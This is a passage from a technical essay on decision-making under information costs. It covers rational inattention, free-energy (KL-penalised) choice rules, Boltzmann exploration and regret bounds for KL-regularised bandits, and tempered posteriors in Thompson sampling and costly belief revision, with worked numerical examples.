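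One difficulty remains. What the agent learns today changes its beliefs tomorrow, and so changes how much it will want to learn then. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka get round this by solving a different problem with the same answer, in which the agent sees the state for nothing. It first commits to a default rule q, which assigns probabilities to actions after each history of past actions and free signals but cannot depend on the state. It then sees the state and may act with different probabilities p, at a charge for departing from the default. It chooses both p and q to maximise

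E Σ_t δ^t { u_t − λ ln [ p_t(a_t | states, history) / q_t(a_t | history) ] }.

The two problems have the same answer because the best default is always the agent's own average behaviour. Measured from that default, the expected charge for departures is exactly the mutual information between states and actions, which is what the agent was paying for in the original problem. But an agent that sees the state has no beliefs about it to manage, so it can treat the value of each future history as fixed. The solution is

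p_t(a) = q_t(a) e^{W_t(a)/λ} / Σ_b q_t(b) e^{W_t(b)/λ},

where W_t(a) = u_t(a) + δE[V_{t+1}] is the payoff from the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and V_t = λ ln Σ_b q_t(b) e^{W_t(b)/λ}. This is the rule for a single choice with the future added to the payoff. If habit or an instructor fixes q from outside, the formula for p still holds, but the charge no longer equals the price of the information used.

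### The virtual cost of unlikely actions

Moving q inside the exponent shows that the agent behaves like an ordinary logit chooser with an extra cost of −λ ln q(a) for each action, which Steiner, Stewart and Matějka call a virtual cost. At λ = 1, it is 0.105 for an action the agent takes 90% of the time and 2.303 for one it takes 10% of the time. The virtual cost represents the information the agent would need before the unusual action looked worthwhile, not an actual payment.

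In the example with a prior of 0.6, the less usual action has a virtual cost 0.927 higher than the usual one. This nearly cancels the payoff of 1 for being right, so in the less likely state the agent chooses correctly only slightly more than half the time.

The virtual cost changes with circumstances, unlike a real cost. The economist John Rust estimated a bus company's cost of replacing an engine from the timing of its replacements, then predicted how many engines it would buy at other prices. Steiner and colleagues argue that this method understates the company's response to a price rise if the company also economises on attention. Replacement becomes rarer, so its virtual cost goes up and the company checks less often whether an engine needs replacing. They make the same point about Kennan and Walker's study of migration, which found surprisingly large costs of moving. Part of these costs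 may be the cost of finding out about wages elsewhere, in which case a subsidy for moving would have more effect than the estimates imply.

### When the agent stops checking

Attention costs can also make an agent look as if it prefers the status quo. In the simplest case that Steiner, Stewart and Matějka study, the agent acts in two successive periods and gets a payoff of 1 each time its action matches the state, with λ = 1 and no discounting. The state changes between the periods with probability γ. If γ is below about 0.16, the agent never changes its action.

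The cut-off follows from the single-choice rule. Information gathered in the first period helps with both choices, so the agent gathers more of it. At γ = 0.1, this raises the probability that the first choice is right from 0.731 to 0.858. Because the state may change before the second period, the probability that the same action is still right drops to 0.787. This is above 0.731, so the agent doesn't check again. The probability falls to 0.731 when γ is about 0.16, and above that cut-off the agent checks again. Halving the information penalty to λ = 0.5 lowers the cut-off to about 0.10.

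The agent does worse in the second period than in the first. With a signal of fixed quality in each period, it would do better in the second because it would have more evidence by then. The agent also has no preference for repeating its first choice, since it switches half the time when the two states are independent.

With an infinite horizon and a state that tends to persist, the agent's actions persist too. In the long run, the probability of each action depends only on the current state and the previous action. Earlier states and actions don't matter because whenever the agent acquires information, it ends with one of two beliefs, one for each action, whatever it believed before. If the payoff for matching one state rises, the agent takes the corresponding action on weaker evidence and requires stronger evidence for the other.

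### Free payoffs can make choices worse

Good's theorem still applies to this agent's payoff after the charge, so free information cannot lower that payoff. It can lower the payoff before the charge, however, because it replaces information that the agent would otherwise have bought.

In a single choice, free information exactly replaces information the agent would have bought. A free hint that moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4 leaves its accuracy at 73.1%. In a repeated problem, the agent also expects free signals in the future, so information it buys now will be less useful later. Suppose the state changes with probability 0.3 in each period, with δ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If payoffs carry no information, the agent matches the state 76.0% of the time, and its information charge is 0.120 per period. If each payoff reveals the state in which the agent just acted, the agent matches the next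 state only 73.1% of the time, but the charge falls to 0.029. Its payoff after the charge therefore rises from 0.640 to 0.702.

Steiner and colleagues illustrate crowding out with a state that changes with probability 0.9, and they report that choices get steadily worse as payoffs become more informative. With their numbers, this cannot be true over the whole range. If the payoff reveals the current state, the agent is 90% sure of the next one and acquires no further information. It is then right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the 88% it manages without free information. Crowding out therefore makes choices worse only while the agent still has a reason to acquire information.

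### Where a bandit fits

A bandit is a special case of this model. The state is the quality of the arms, which doesn't change, and the free signal is the payoff of the arm just pulled. The agent can also research the arms before each pull, but this incurs an information penalty. The bits in a payoff carry no penalty, unlike those in the previous section's examples. A very high λ therefore rules out research but still lets the agent explore by pulling arms, which leaves the ordinary Bayesian bandit and its optimal policy.

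The earlier two-pull example shows how payoffs and research interact. One arm is known to pay 0.5. The other succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, which the agent initially considers equally likely. There is no discounting, and research on the uncertain arm costs 0.3 per bit. The table compares an agent that sees its payoffs only at the end with one that sees each payoff immediately.

| | Payoffs seen only at the end | Payoffs seen at once |
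|---|---|---|
| Belief after research that favours the uncertain arm | 0.800 | 0.645 |
| Belief after research that favours the known arm | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| Expected payoff from two pulls | 1.180 | 1.151 |
| Cost of research | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Payoff after the cost | 1.097 | 1.109 |

An agent that will see the first payoff can try the uncertain arm on weaker evidence, because it can switch after a failure. It starts with that arm 68% of the time instead of 50%. It also does half as much research, because it can learn by pulling the arm instead. Its expected payoff before subtracting the cost is lower.

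A price per bit may not be a good way to charge for research. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group to compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each yields one bit if the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, but their costs don't depend on the number of bits. Sims limits rational inattention to information that is available but that a person has yet to absorb, whereas the first patient to receive a new drug produces information that nobody had before. In a bandit, rational inattention therefore suits what the agent could have read about the arms better than what only a pull can reveal.

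In *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) separate the two activities completely. Their agent invests in one of two projects and can direct its attention to either, and it learns only through attention. Attention is free but limited to a fixed amount per period. In the long run the agent always ends up with the better project, whereas an agent following the optimal policy in an ordinary bandit may abandon a good arm for ever. As with optional looking, no index computed for each project separately gives the best policy, because the value of news about one project depends on the other. The best choice may even be to study the project that looks much worse, since the agent will use the other one unless it learns something surprising. With a penalty on attention, this agent too would have a reason to stop learning before it was certain.

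### When learning faster costs more

Under a linear charge, as in Barilla's model, the agent has no reason to spread its learning over time. To study how long an agent takes over a single decision, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka therefore replace the charge with a cap on the information the agent can process per period. For a range of waiting costs, the agent is then equally accurate no matter when it decides. It takes longest to decide when the cap is intermediate, because it gains little by waiting when the cap is low and soon knows enough when the cap is high.

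Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, get gradual learning without a cap. Their agent pays c(n) per unit of time to run experiments at intensity n, and c is convex, so that doubling the pace more than doubles the cost. A research laboratory that wants to go faster has to hire less able people and duplicates more of its own work. The agent discounts the future at rate r and eventually stops to make one final decision. If v is the value of its position and B is the benefit per unit of experimentation, then

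rv = max over n of { −c(n) + nB }.

At the best intensity, the marginal cost c′(n) equals B. Substituting this gives rv = nc′(n) − c(n), and because c is convex, the right-hand side increases with n. The agent therefore chooses a higher intensity when its position is more valuable. With c(n) = n², the intensity is √(rv), so it doubles when the position is worth four times as much.

The agent experiments most when a good outcome is close, although one might expect it to do so when it is least certain. The left-hand side, rv, is what the agent loses by putting off its decision for a moment, and this loss is greatest when a good outcome is close. An impatient agent also prefers to leave the most expensive work until it is near a decision. Moscarini and Smith give the example of drug trials, which proceed in phases of increasing size, though they accept that worries about side effects are a major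 reason. Effort moves the other way in an ordinary bandit, where the cost of exploring is the payoff given up by pulling a risky arm. That cost shrinks as the agent grows more optimistic about the arm.

As c approaches a straight line, their agent does all its learning in one very large experiment at the start. Their cost also differs from an entropy charge because it depends on the number of observations, so an agent that is nearly certain incurs the full cost of an observation that teaches it almost nothing. *Information Design Possibility Set* (2018) makes the cost convex in the fall in entropy. This gives the agent a reason to divide its learning between periods, and its final confidence can depend on its prior instead of always being 73.1%.

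### How much the agent must already know

Rational inattention assumes that an agent has limited powers of thought. Yet to find the best q, the agent needs to know the payoff of every action in every state, how likely each state is and how the states change. It then has to solve a problem that is harder than the original choice, which such an agent seems unlikely to manage.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that nobody has to do the calculation. They regard the theory as a description of how people behave once they have made the same kind of choice many times, having found a good way to direct their attention by thinking about it once, by trial and error or through evolution. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at. They concede that the theory fits new and hurried decisions less well, such as what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre. The agent's prior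 does not have to be correct either, but a wrong prior does more damage than usual, because it also leads the agent to look in the wrong places. (Whether entropy is the right measure of the effort is a separate dispute.)

The reply works when the decision-maker has experience with similar bandits. A doctor who has seen many new drugs for the same illness has a fair idea of how often a new one beats the old, and so of how much to read about the next one. The reply fails for someone facing a single unfamiliar set of arms, because the optimal default depends on how often each arm will turn out to be worth choosing, which is much of what that person is trying to learn.

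## Charging for departures from habit

Someone who faces unfamiliar arms may be unable to work out the best default policy, but will usually have some default, such as the drug their hospital normally prescribes. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, take that default as given and describe deliberation as turning it into a chosen policy, with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence of the chosen policy from the default. They give the example of looking for the longest straw in a very large pile. Measuring every straw would take too long, so a limited agent draws straws until it finds one that is long enough. Its default determines which straws it is likely to draw.

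### The free-energy rule

Let U(a) be the expected payoff of arm a and q(a) its default probability, which must be above zero for every arm. The agent chooses probabilities p to maximise

F(p) = Σ_a p(a) U(a) − λ Σ_a p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)].

The literature calls F the free energy, after a related quantity in physics. To find the best p, define

p*(a) = q(a) e^{U(a)/λ} / Z, where Z = Σ_b q(b) e^{U(b)/λ}.

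Taking logarithms gives U(a) = λ ln [p*(a)/q(a)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

F(p) = λ ln Z − λ D(p‖p*).

The divergence D is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only best policy, and its free energy is λ ln Z. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is the same as in rational inattention, except that q is given in advance rather than solved for. As λ falls towards 0, the policy approaches always picking the best arm, and λ ln Z approaches that arm's payoff. As λ grows, the policy approaches the default, and λ ln Z approaches the default's average payoff.

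Suppose two arms have estimated means of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ is 0.1 per nat. The factor e^{U/λ} is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as large for the first arm as for the second.

| | Even default | Default with 0.9 on the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the better arm | 0.881 | 0.451 |
| Expected payoff | 0.576 | 0.490 |
| Departure from the default, in nats | 0.328 | 0.408 |
| Payoff after the charge | 0.543 | 0.449 |

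With the lopsided default, the agent picks the worse arm more often than not, even though it ranks the arms correctly. Taking the better arm every time would incur a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.230, which is more than the difference between the arms. For the agent to pick the better arm 90% of the time, λ would have to fall to about 0.046.

The default may also move, with each chosen policy becoming the next default. The penalty then only delays the switch to the better arm. An agent whose default puts probability 0.9 on the worse arm picks the better one with probability 0.451 the first time, 0.858 the second and 0.978 the third. Mistakes build up in the same way. If the agent makes three choices using estimates that swap the two arms' values, it needs three more with the correct estimates to return to its original default.

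In a bandit, the effect of the charge depends on where the default comes from. In rational inattention, and in *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) when the agent faces many situations, the default is the agent's own average behaviour. But a simple bandit presents the same arms on every pull. If the agent's situation never changed and its default were its own average behaviour, it could always pull the best arm, which would then be its default, and incur no charge. The charge affects its choices only if the default comes from somewhere else or its situation includes something that changes, such as its belief.

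### Randomness that ignores the evidence

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, had long used this formula with an even default as a simple way to explore. They call it softmax or Boltzmann exploration. The agent usually pulls the arm with the highest estimate, but it sometimes pulls others, less often as λ falls.

Still and Precup derived a version of the rule from an information penalty in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*. They treated the action as a compressed summary of the agent's situation and, among policies with the same return, looked for the one whose actions carry the least information about that situation. The solution is a softmax rule that favours actions the agent already takes often. It explores only through random variation, which disappears as λ approaches 0. They therefore added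 a reward for behaviour that carries information about the future, which gives the agent a reason to explore even when its choices are no longer random.

The random variation depends only on the estimated means. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, an even default and λ = 0.1, the agent picks the second arm 12% of the time whether it has pulled each arm five times or five thousand times. This may be too little exploration after five pulls of each arm, and it is almost certainly too much after five thousand.

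Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) show in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* how much harm this can do. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 with a probability somewhat above one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose the better arm gives 0 on its first pull, leaving its average at 0. At λ = 0.1, the agent pulls it again only about once in 150 pulls. If λ shrinks faster than 1/(2 ln t) from the start, where t is the number of pulls so far, the agent has a positive probability of never pulling the better arm again, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

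Lowering λ more slowly can leave the agent pulling the worse arm too often. To avoid this, λ would have to fall roughly as fast as the gap between the means divided by ln t, even if the agent knew the means. When the gap is below one half, that is already faster than 1/(2 ln t). Holding λ constant at first and lowering it later can work, but the right time to start lowering it depends on the gap and on the total number of pulls.

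A prior reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the agent initially considered every success rate equally likely, its estimate after one failure would be 1/3 instead of 0, and it would return to the arm about once in six pulls. But it would treat an estimate of 1/3 based on a thousand pulls the same way.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose a remedy based on another description of softmax. An agent can follow the softmax rule by adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by λ, to each arm's estimate and picking the arm with the highest total. The remedy replaces the common λ with a separate scale for each arm, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has pulled it. An arm with 4 pulls therefore gets ten times as much noise as an arm with 400. The regret then grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the total number of pulls, and the agent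 doesn't need to know the gap.

Sledge and Príncipe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Value of Information*, keep a single λ. They use Ruslan Stratonovich's theory of the value of information to derive a softmax rule with a penalty for changing an initial policy. They prove logarithmic regret for a modified version of this rule with a schedule for lowering λ, but setting the schedule requires knowing the mean payoffs, which the agent is trying to learn. Without that knowledge, they get regret slightly above logarithmic.

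### Planning over beliefs with a policy penalty

The rule responds to uncertainty once U(a) includes what the agent will learn from the arm. With the belief b as the state, the penalised version of the Bellman equation has the same form as in the dynamic theory of rational inattention, but with a fixed default:

F(b) = λ ln Σ_a q(a) exp { [ r(b, a) + δ Σ_y P(y | b, a) F(b′) ] / λ }.

The expression in square brackets, which takes the place of U(a), is the same as in the ordinary Bellman equation, with F instead of V.

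Take the earlier example with two undiscounted pulls, a known arm that pays 0.5 and an uncertain arm that succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Let λ be 0.1 per nat, and let the default choose each arm half the time. If the agent is 40% sure that the uncertain arm's success probability is 0.8, that arm's expected payoff is 0.44, and the agent starts with it 43% of the time. If the agent knew that the arm paid 0.44, it would start with it only 35% of the time. The difference arises because the first pull of an uncertain arm gives the agent information it can use in choosing the second.

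The penalty also makes information less useful. Without it, seeing the first result at even odds adds 0.09 to the value of the second pull. At λ = 0.1 it adds only 0.036, because the agent still takes the known arm 14% of the time after a success and returns to the uncertain arm just as often after a failure. The belief at which the agent is equally likely to start with either arm rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Penalizing departures from an even default therefore makes the agent try arms it would otherwise avoid, even though the results are less useful to it.

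Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, add a second parameter, β, for how far the agent trusts its beliefs. Suppose an arm has expected payoff U_θ if the unknown fact about it is θ. Their agent values the arm at

(1/β) ln E[e^{βU_θ}],

where the expectation uses the agent's belief about θ, and then applies the free-energy rule to these values. A positive β gives more weight to the possibility that the arm is good, and a negative β to the possibility that it is bad. As β approaches 0, the value becomes the ordinary expected payoff.

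At even odds, the uncertain arm is worth 0.671 to an optimistic agent with β = 5 and 0.329 to a pessimistic agent with β = −5, while the known arm is worth 0.5 to both. With λ = 0.1 and a default policy that picks each arm equally often, the optimist picks the uncertain arm 85% of the time and the pessimist picks it 15% of the time. The effect of β fades as the agent becomes sure what the uncertain arm is like, but the randomness due to λ remains.

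Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying their version of the Bellman equation converges to a single solution. Small λ with β near 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian planner, and small λ with a very negative β gives one that prepares for the worst case. But their agent's beliefs stay fixed while it plans, so it doesn't account for what it might learn from an arm. Its optimism leads it to try uncertain arms whether or not the result could change a later choice. Adding the belief to the state, as in the equation above, would let the agent account for what it might learn, but would require many more states.

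### Low regret against a modest benchmark

A bandit whose objective includes this penalty is called a KL-regularised bandit. Much of the recent interest in it comes from language model training, where developers often penalise departures from an earlier version of the model. The agent knows its default but has to learn the payoffs. Its regret is the sum over pulls of F(p*) − F(p_t), where p* is the policy it would choose if it knew the payoffs and p_t is the policy it uses on pull t.

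Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, nearly settle how fast this regret must grow. For K arms and T pulls, they analyse an algorithm whose regret is at most of order (K/λ) log² T, ignoring smaller factors, when λ is above about √(K/T). They also show that every algorithm has regret of at least order (K/λ) log T on some problem. They suspect that the upper bound has an extra factor of log T because they require the guarantee to hold with high probability, not merely on average. When λ is smaller than √(K/T), the penalty hardly matters, and the regret is of order √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit. With four arms and a million pulls, this threshold is a λ of about 0.002.

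Their algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff and then applies the free-energy rule to the totals. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls the arm more often. In simulations with four arms and a million pulls, the worst-case regret without a penalty grew roughly as √T. With a penalty, it grew more and more slowly, and larger values of λ slowed it more.

The slower growth follows from the formula for F(p). A policy p falls short of the best penalised policy by λ D(p‖p*), and for small errors in the agent's estimates this divergence is proportional to the square of the error. In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that estimates the gap as 0.1 instead of 0.2 loses 0.0083 per pull. An agent that estimates it as 0.15 makes half the error but loses only 0.0017, about a fifth as much. The error in an average of n results is typically about 1/√n, so the loss is about 1/n, and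 adding up 1/n over T pulls gives log T. An ordinary bound is found by adding up the errors themselves, which gives √T. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier analyses arrived at √T because they neglected the penalty term.

An agent with low regret by this measure can still keep pulling worse arms, because the benchmark is the best penalised policy, which pulls them for ever. In the same example with an even default, that policy averages 0.576 successes per pull, so over a million pulls it has about 23,800 fewer successes than the better arm. If the default puts probability 0.9 on the worse arm, the shortfall is about 110,000. In both cases the policy has zero regret in Ji and colleagues' sense. They warn that an algorithm can have logarithmic regret by this standard without doing well by the ordinary one. As λ grows, the bound (K/λ)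 log² T shrinks because the benchmark moves closer to the default, which the agent knows from the start.

The change of benchmark also explains why softmax without any bonus can look much better here than it did to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study an agent that estimates the payoffs, applies the free-energy rule to the estimates and does nothing else to explore. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two such policies give to the same arm differ by at most a factor of e^{2/λ}. Each policy the agent uses therefore provides some evidence about every arm that a later policy might use. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) had already used this idea to show that the regret grows only logarithmically. Wang and colleagues also remove from the regret bound a factor for the complexity of the agent's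 set of hypotheses about the payoffs.

The remaining factor, e^{2/λ}, grows rapidly as λ shrinks. It is 7.4 at λ = 1 but about 485 million at λ = 0.1, where the guarantee is of no practical use. For small λ, a method with an explicit bonus for uncertain actions has a better bound. Wang and colleagues compared the methods with and without the bonus in a small simulation with three situations, three actions and 5,000 rounds, varying λ from 2 down to 0.0005. The method without the bonus did much better at large and moderate λ, but at the smallest values it sometimes stayed with inferior actions and did worse than the method with the bonus.

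Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues judge softmax by whether it eventually stops pulling the worse arm. Meeting that standard requires λ to fall, but early bad luck can then leave the policy permanently stuck on the worse arm. Wang and colleagues keep λ fixed and treat the continued random pulls, which the first standard counts as waste, as part of the ideal policy. Someone who only wants the highest payoff has no reason to use this more lenient standard. It makes sense if departing from the default has real drawbacks, for example because patients and staff are used to a treatment.

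### Does the charge describe limited thinking?

Ortega and colleagues intend the charge to model an agent with too little time or computing power to find the best option. But the free-energy rule requires the payoff of every arm, and an agent that has every payoff could pick the largest. In a bandit, the penalised Bellman equation has as many belief states as the ordinary one, so an agent that can't solve the ordinary equation can't be expected to solve the penalised one either.

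Ortega and colleagues raise a similar objection to meta-reasoning, in which an agent weighs the payoff of a policy against the cost of working it out. Weighing the two is a new optimisation problem, typically harder than the original. Solving it also has a cost, which the agent would have to weigh in a third problem, and so on without end.

They reply that the agent never considers the charge. It tries to solve the original problem, runs out of time and acts on what it has worked out so far. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had solved the penalised problem. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) makes this a condition of the theory by not allowing the agent to reason about the cost of its own planning.

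The case for KL divergence in particular rests on a model of search. An agent draws at random from a large set until it hits a target. If each draw hits with probability x, the agent needs 1/x draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost of the search to fall continuously as x rises, and to be the same whether the agent narrows the search in one stage or two. Only a multiple of −ln x meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. For an agent that doesn't yet know which option it will end up with, the KL divergence appears as an extra cost on top of the average cost for each option. To turn this result into the free energy, however, they define an option's utility as the negative of its search cost, apart from a constant. In a bandit, the payoffs come from the arms and needn't be related to search costs. For example, a drug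 that cures more patients isn't necessarily easier to find.

They also describe a search that follows the free-energy rule exactly without calculating Z. The agent draws an arm from its default and accepts it with probability e^{(U(a)−U*)/λ}, where U* is a target at least as high as the best arm's payoff, drawing again after each rejection. With means of 0.6 and 0.4, λ = 0.1 and a target of 0.6, the search takes 1.8 draws on average from the even default and 4.5 from the lopsided one. Splitting the options into finer ones does not increase the number of draws. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the method with a million options, where an exhaustive search would evaluate every one.

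The method needs a good target, though. An agent that didn't know the best payoff was 0.6 might set the target at 1, the highest possible payoff, to be safe. It would then need an average of 96 draws from the even default, or 246 from the lopsided one, to choose between two arms it could have compared directly.

Not every interrupted search behaves like a solution to the penalised problem with a fixed λ. Consider an agent that has time for exactly three draws from its default and keeps the best arm it has seen. With the even default, it picks the better arm 87.5% of the time, which matches the free-energy rule at λ ≈ 0.103. With the lopsided default, it picks the better arm 27% of the time, but the rule with the same λ predicts 44%. The three-draw agent also ignores how much better one arm is than the other, whereas the free-energy rule depends on that gap. The reply therefore holds for the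 accept-or-reject search but not for this one, which may be more natural.

Ortega and Lee concede that, for any policy whatever, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Showing that an agent behaves as if it maximised free energy in one problem is thus weak evidence. The theory says something definite only if a single λ, fitted in one problem, predicts the agent's choices when the payoffs or the default change. (Experiments with people have tested a related charge, on policy complexity.)

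Ortega and Lee also give an interpretation of the charge that doesn't involve limited thinking. They prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who can reduce the payoffs after the agent has chosen its probabilities, but incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with the reductions. At the solution, the adversary has made every arm equally attractive. In the example with the even default, it subtracts 0.057 from the better arm and adds 0.143 to the worse one, up to a constant, so that both are worth 0.543. Choosing at random protects the agent because the adversary would reduce the payoff of any arm the agent relied on too heavily.

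*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) describes the charge as the price of insurance and extends the argument to other measures of divergence. In the example, the agent expects 0.576 if its estimates are right and is guaranteed 0.543 against the adversary, so the charge is the difference, 0.033. The protection covers only errors of the kind and size that the penalty implies, and beyond those the loss could be arbitrarily large. In a bandit, an estimate is most likely to be wrong when it is based on few pulls, so an agent that wanted insurance against bad estimates would need less of it as results came in, but with a fixed λ it keeps giving up expected reward for the same protection.

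## Charging for changes of belief

The free-energy rule makes an agent slow to act on its estimates but doesn't affect how it forms them. Another approach penalizes changes to the estimates. The agent has already seen the evidence, so it can't reduce the penalty by observing less, but it can do so by changing its estimates less than the evidence warrants.

### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

Let π(θ) be the agent's prior over an arm's success rate θ, and let P(x | θ) be the probability of the results x that it has seen. The agent chooses a new belief q to maximise

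E_q[ln P(x | θ)] − λ D(q‖π).

The first term measures how well the belief fits the results. The second is a penalty of λ for each nat by which the belief departs from the prior. This is the free-energy problem with log-likelihood in place of payoff and the prior in place of the default policy, so the solution has the same form:

q(θ) ∝ π(θ) P(x | θ)^{1/λ}.

At λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, so in this account even an ordinary Bayesian incurs a penalty for changing its beliefs. If λ fell to 0, the agent would become certain of whichever success rate fits best, so 8 successes in 10 pulls would convince it that the rate is exactly 0.8. For λ above 1, the result is a tempered posterior, in which each observation counts as 1/λ of an observation. Here λ is the amount of fit, not payoff, that the agent gives up per nat.

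If an arm with a uniform prior gives 8 successes in 10 pulls, the agent at λ = 2 counts them as 4 successes in 5 pulls.

| | Prior | λ = 1 (Bayes) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Beta(1,1) | Beta(9,3) | Beta(5,2) |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Fit to the results | −10.00 | −5.46 | −5.83 |
| Change from the prior, in nats | 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Moving from the tempered belief to the Bayesian one would improve the fit by 0.38 and require another 0.26 nats of change. The improvement outweighs the added penalty at 1 per nat, which comes to 0.26, but not at 2 per nat, which comes to 0.52.

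Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, trace this way of deriving Bayes' rule to a 1988 paper by Arnold Zellner. Zellner compared the information in the prior and the data with the information that comes out of the update. By his measure, every rule except Bayes' loses information, and the loss equals the KL divergence of the chosen belief from the Bayesian posterior. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif point out that this conclusion depends on the measure. A belief concentrated more tightly around the true value than the Bayesian posterior would also count as losing information, although most people would call it more informative.

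### A charge that can increase exploration

A tempered posterior is wider than a Bayesian one, so Thompson sampling more often pulls an arm that looks inferior. Suppose the arm succeeded in only 2 of its 10 pulls, and the alternative has a known mean reward of 0.5. A Bayesian sampler then pulls the uncertain arm 3.3% of the time, while a sampler with λ = 2 pulls it 10.9% of the time. The extra exploration fades as results come in, because the tempered posterior after 20 pulls with the same proportion of successes matches the Bayesian posterior after 10. Exploration does not fade in this way under a softmax rule with a fixed λ.

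Penalties on learning can therefore either reduce exploration or prolong it, although this is an inference from the models and not a published result. In the earlier two-pull example, an unavoidable penalty per bit made an optimising agent less willing to try the uncertain arm. A penalty on changing beliefs leaves a Thompson sampler unsure for longer, so it keeps exploring.

An agent that plans ahead may react differently. In the two-pull example, a success multiplies a Bayesian's odds that the arm is good by 4. At λ = 4 it multiplies them by only about 1.41. An agent that starts with a belief below 0.414 would then still prefer the known arm after a success, so if it foresees its own stubbornness, it has no reason to try the uncertain arm. Its threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.414. (For λ below about 3.4 the threshold doesn't move, because a success still changes the agent's choice wherever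 exploring was worthwhile.)

*Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2023) tested tempered sampling on two arms with success rates of 0.60 and 0.58. Over 5,000 pulls, average regret rose from 27.2 with ordinary Thompson sampling (λ = 1) to 33.7 at λ = 4. But regret at the 95th percentile, which only the unluckiest 5% of runs exceeded, fell from 81.9 to 58.9. Ordinary sampling did better in typical runs, but in unlucky ones it settled on the worse arm early and explored too little to recover. Tempering also makes the prior matter for longer, which helps if the prior is good and hurts if it is misleading. A prior worth 20 observations outweighs the data for about 20 pulls of an arm at λ = 1 and about 80 at λ = 4.

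The case for tempering is different when the arms share unknown parameters. In a linear bandit, each arm's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the same d unknown coefficients. Earlier proofs that Thompson sampling has low regret in this setting widened the posterior by a factor added to make the proof work. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, show that tempering with λ proportional to d has the same effect. Without tempering, the posterior narrows so quickly that the sampler seldom draws optimistic values, and their bound on regret grows exponentially with d. This is only an upper bound, so ordinary Thompson sampling may do better. With tempering, the bound is of order d^{3/2}√T log T over T pulls. They also prove that regret under this much tempering can be of order d^{3/2}√T, whereas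 the best possible method achieves order d√T.

Neither paper assumes that changing one's mind is costly. They temper the posterior because a wider one can make the sampler explore better.

### When the agent prefers some beliefs to others

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, do treat revision as costly. Their examples include a scientist who retracts a cherished hypothesis and a politician who breaks with the party. They count mental effort and energy among the costs as well as lost standing, and they measure the total by λ times the KL divergence from the prior. Their agent also gets utility from the belief itself, because it may be comforting or popular. If believing in state s has value v(s), and α is the weight on fitting the evidence, the best belief is

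q(s) ∝ π(s) P(x | s)^{α/λ} e^{v(s)/λ}.

With v constant and α = 1, this is the tempered posterior again.

They ran three small simulations, each with a single update. In the first, an agent with a prior of 0.3 received evidence of varying strength. A higher λ kept it closer to the prior, and a higher α made it more responsive to the evidence. In the second, the agent chose between two pieces of evidence, one that supported the belief it wanted but required a large revision and one that contradicted that belief but required a small revision. It chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the contradicting evidence when λ was above a threshold. In the third, two agents with the same prior saw the same evidence but wanted to believe opposite things. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ and α were low, and moved closer together as either parameter rose.

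In the second and third simulations, a higher cost of revision reduced the bias, although Hyland and Albarracin present these results as showing how costs of revision could produce confirmation bias and polarisation. In the formula, the preference moves agents away from the prior and the penalty keeps them near it. For example, if two agents with opposite preferences start at 0.5, see uninformative evidence and value their preferred belief at 1, they end at 0.73 and 0.27 when λ = 1 but at 0.52 and 0.48 when λ = 10. The simulations reproduce patterns of behaviour only qualitatively, and Hyland and Albarracin acknowledge that the model still needs to be tested on people.

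The preference would be more dangerous over many pulls because it would enter every update. The earlier arm, for example, succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. With α = 1, each pull of a bad arm lowers the log odds that it is good by 0.83/λ on average, while the preference raises them by v/λ. If v is above 0.83, the agent eventually becomes certain that the bad arm is good, whatever the value of λ.

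### Why KL divergence, and when the result is still Bayesian

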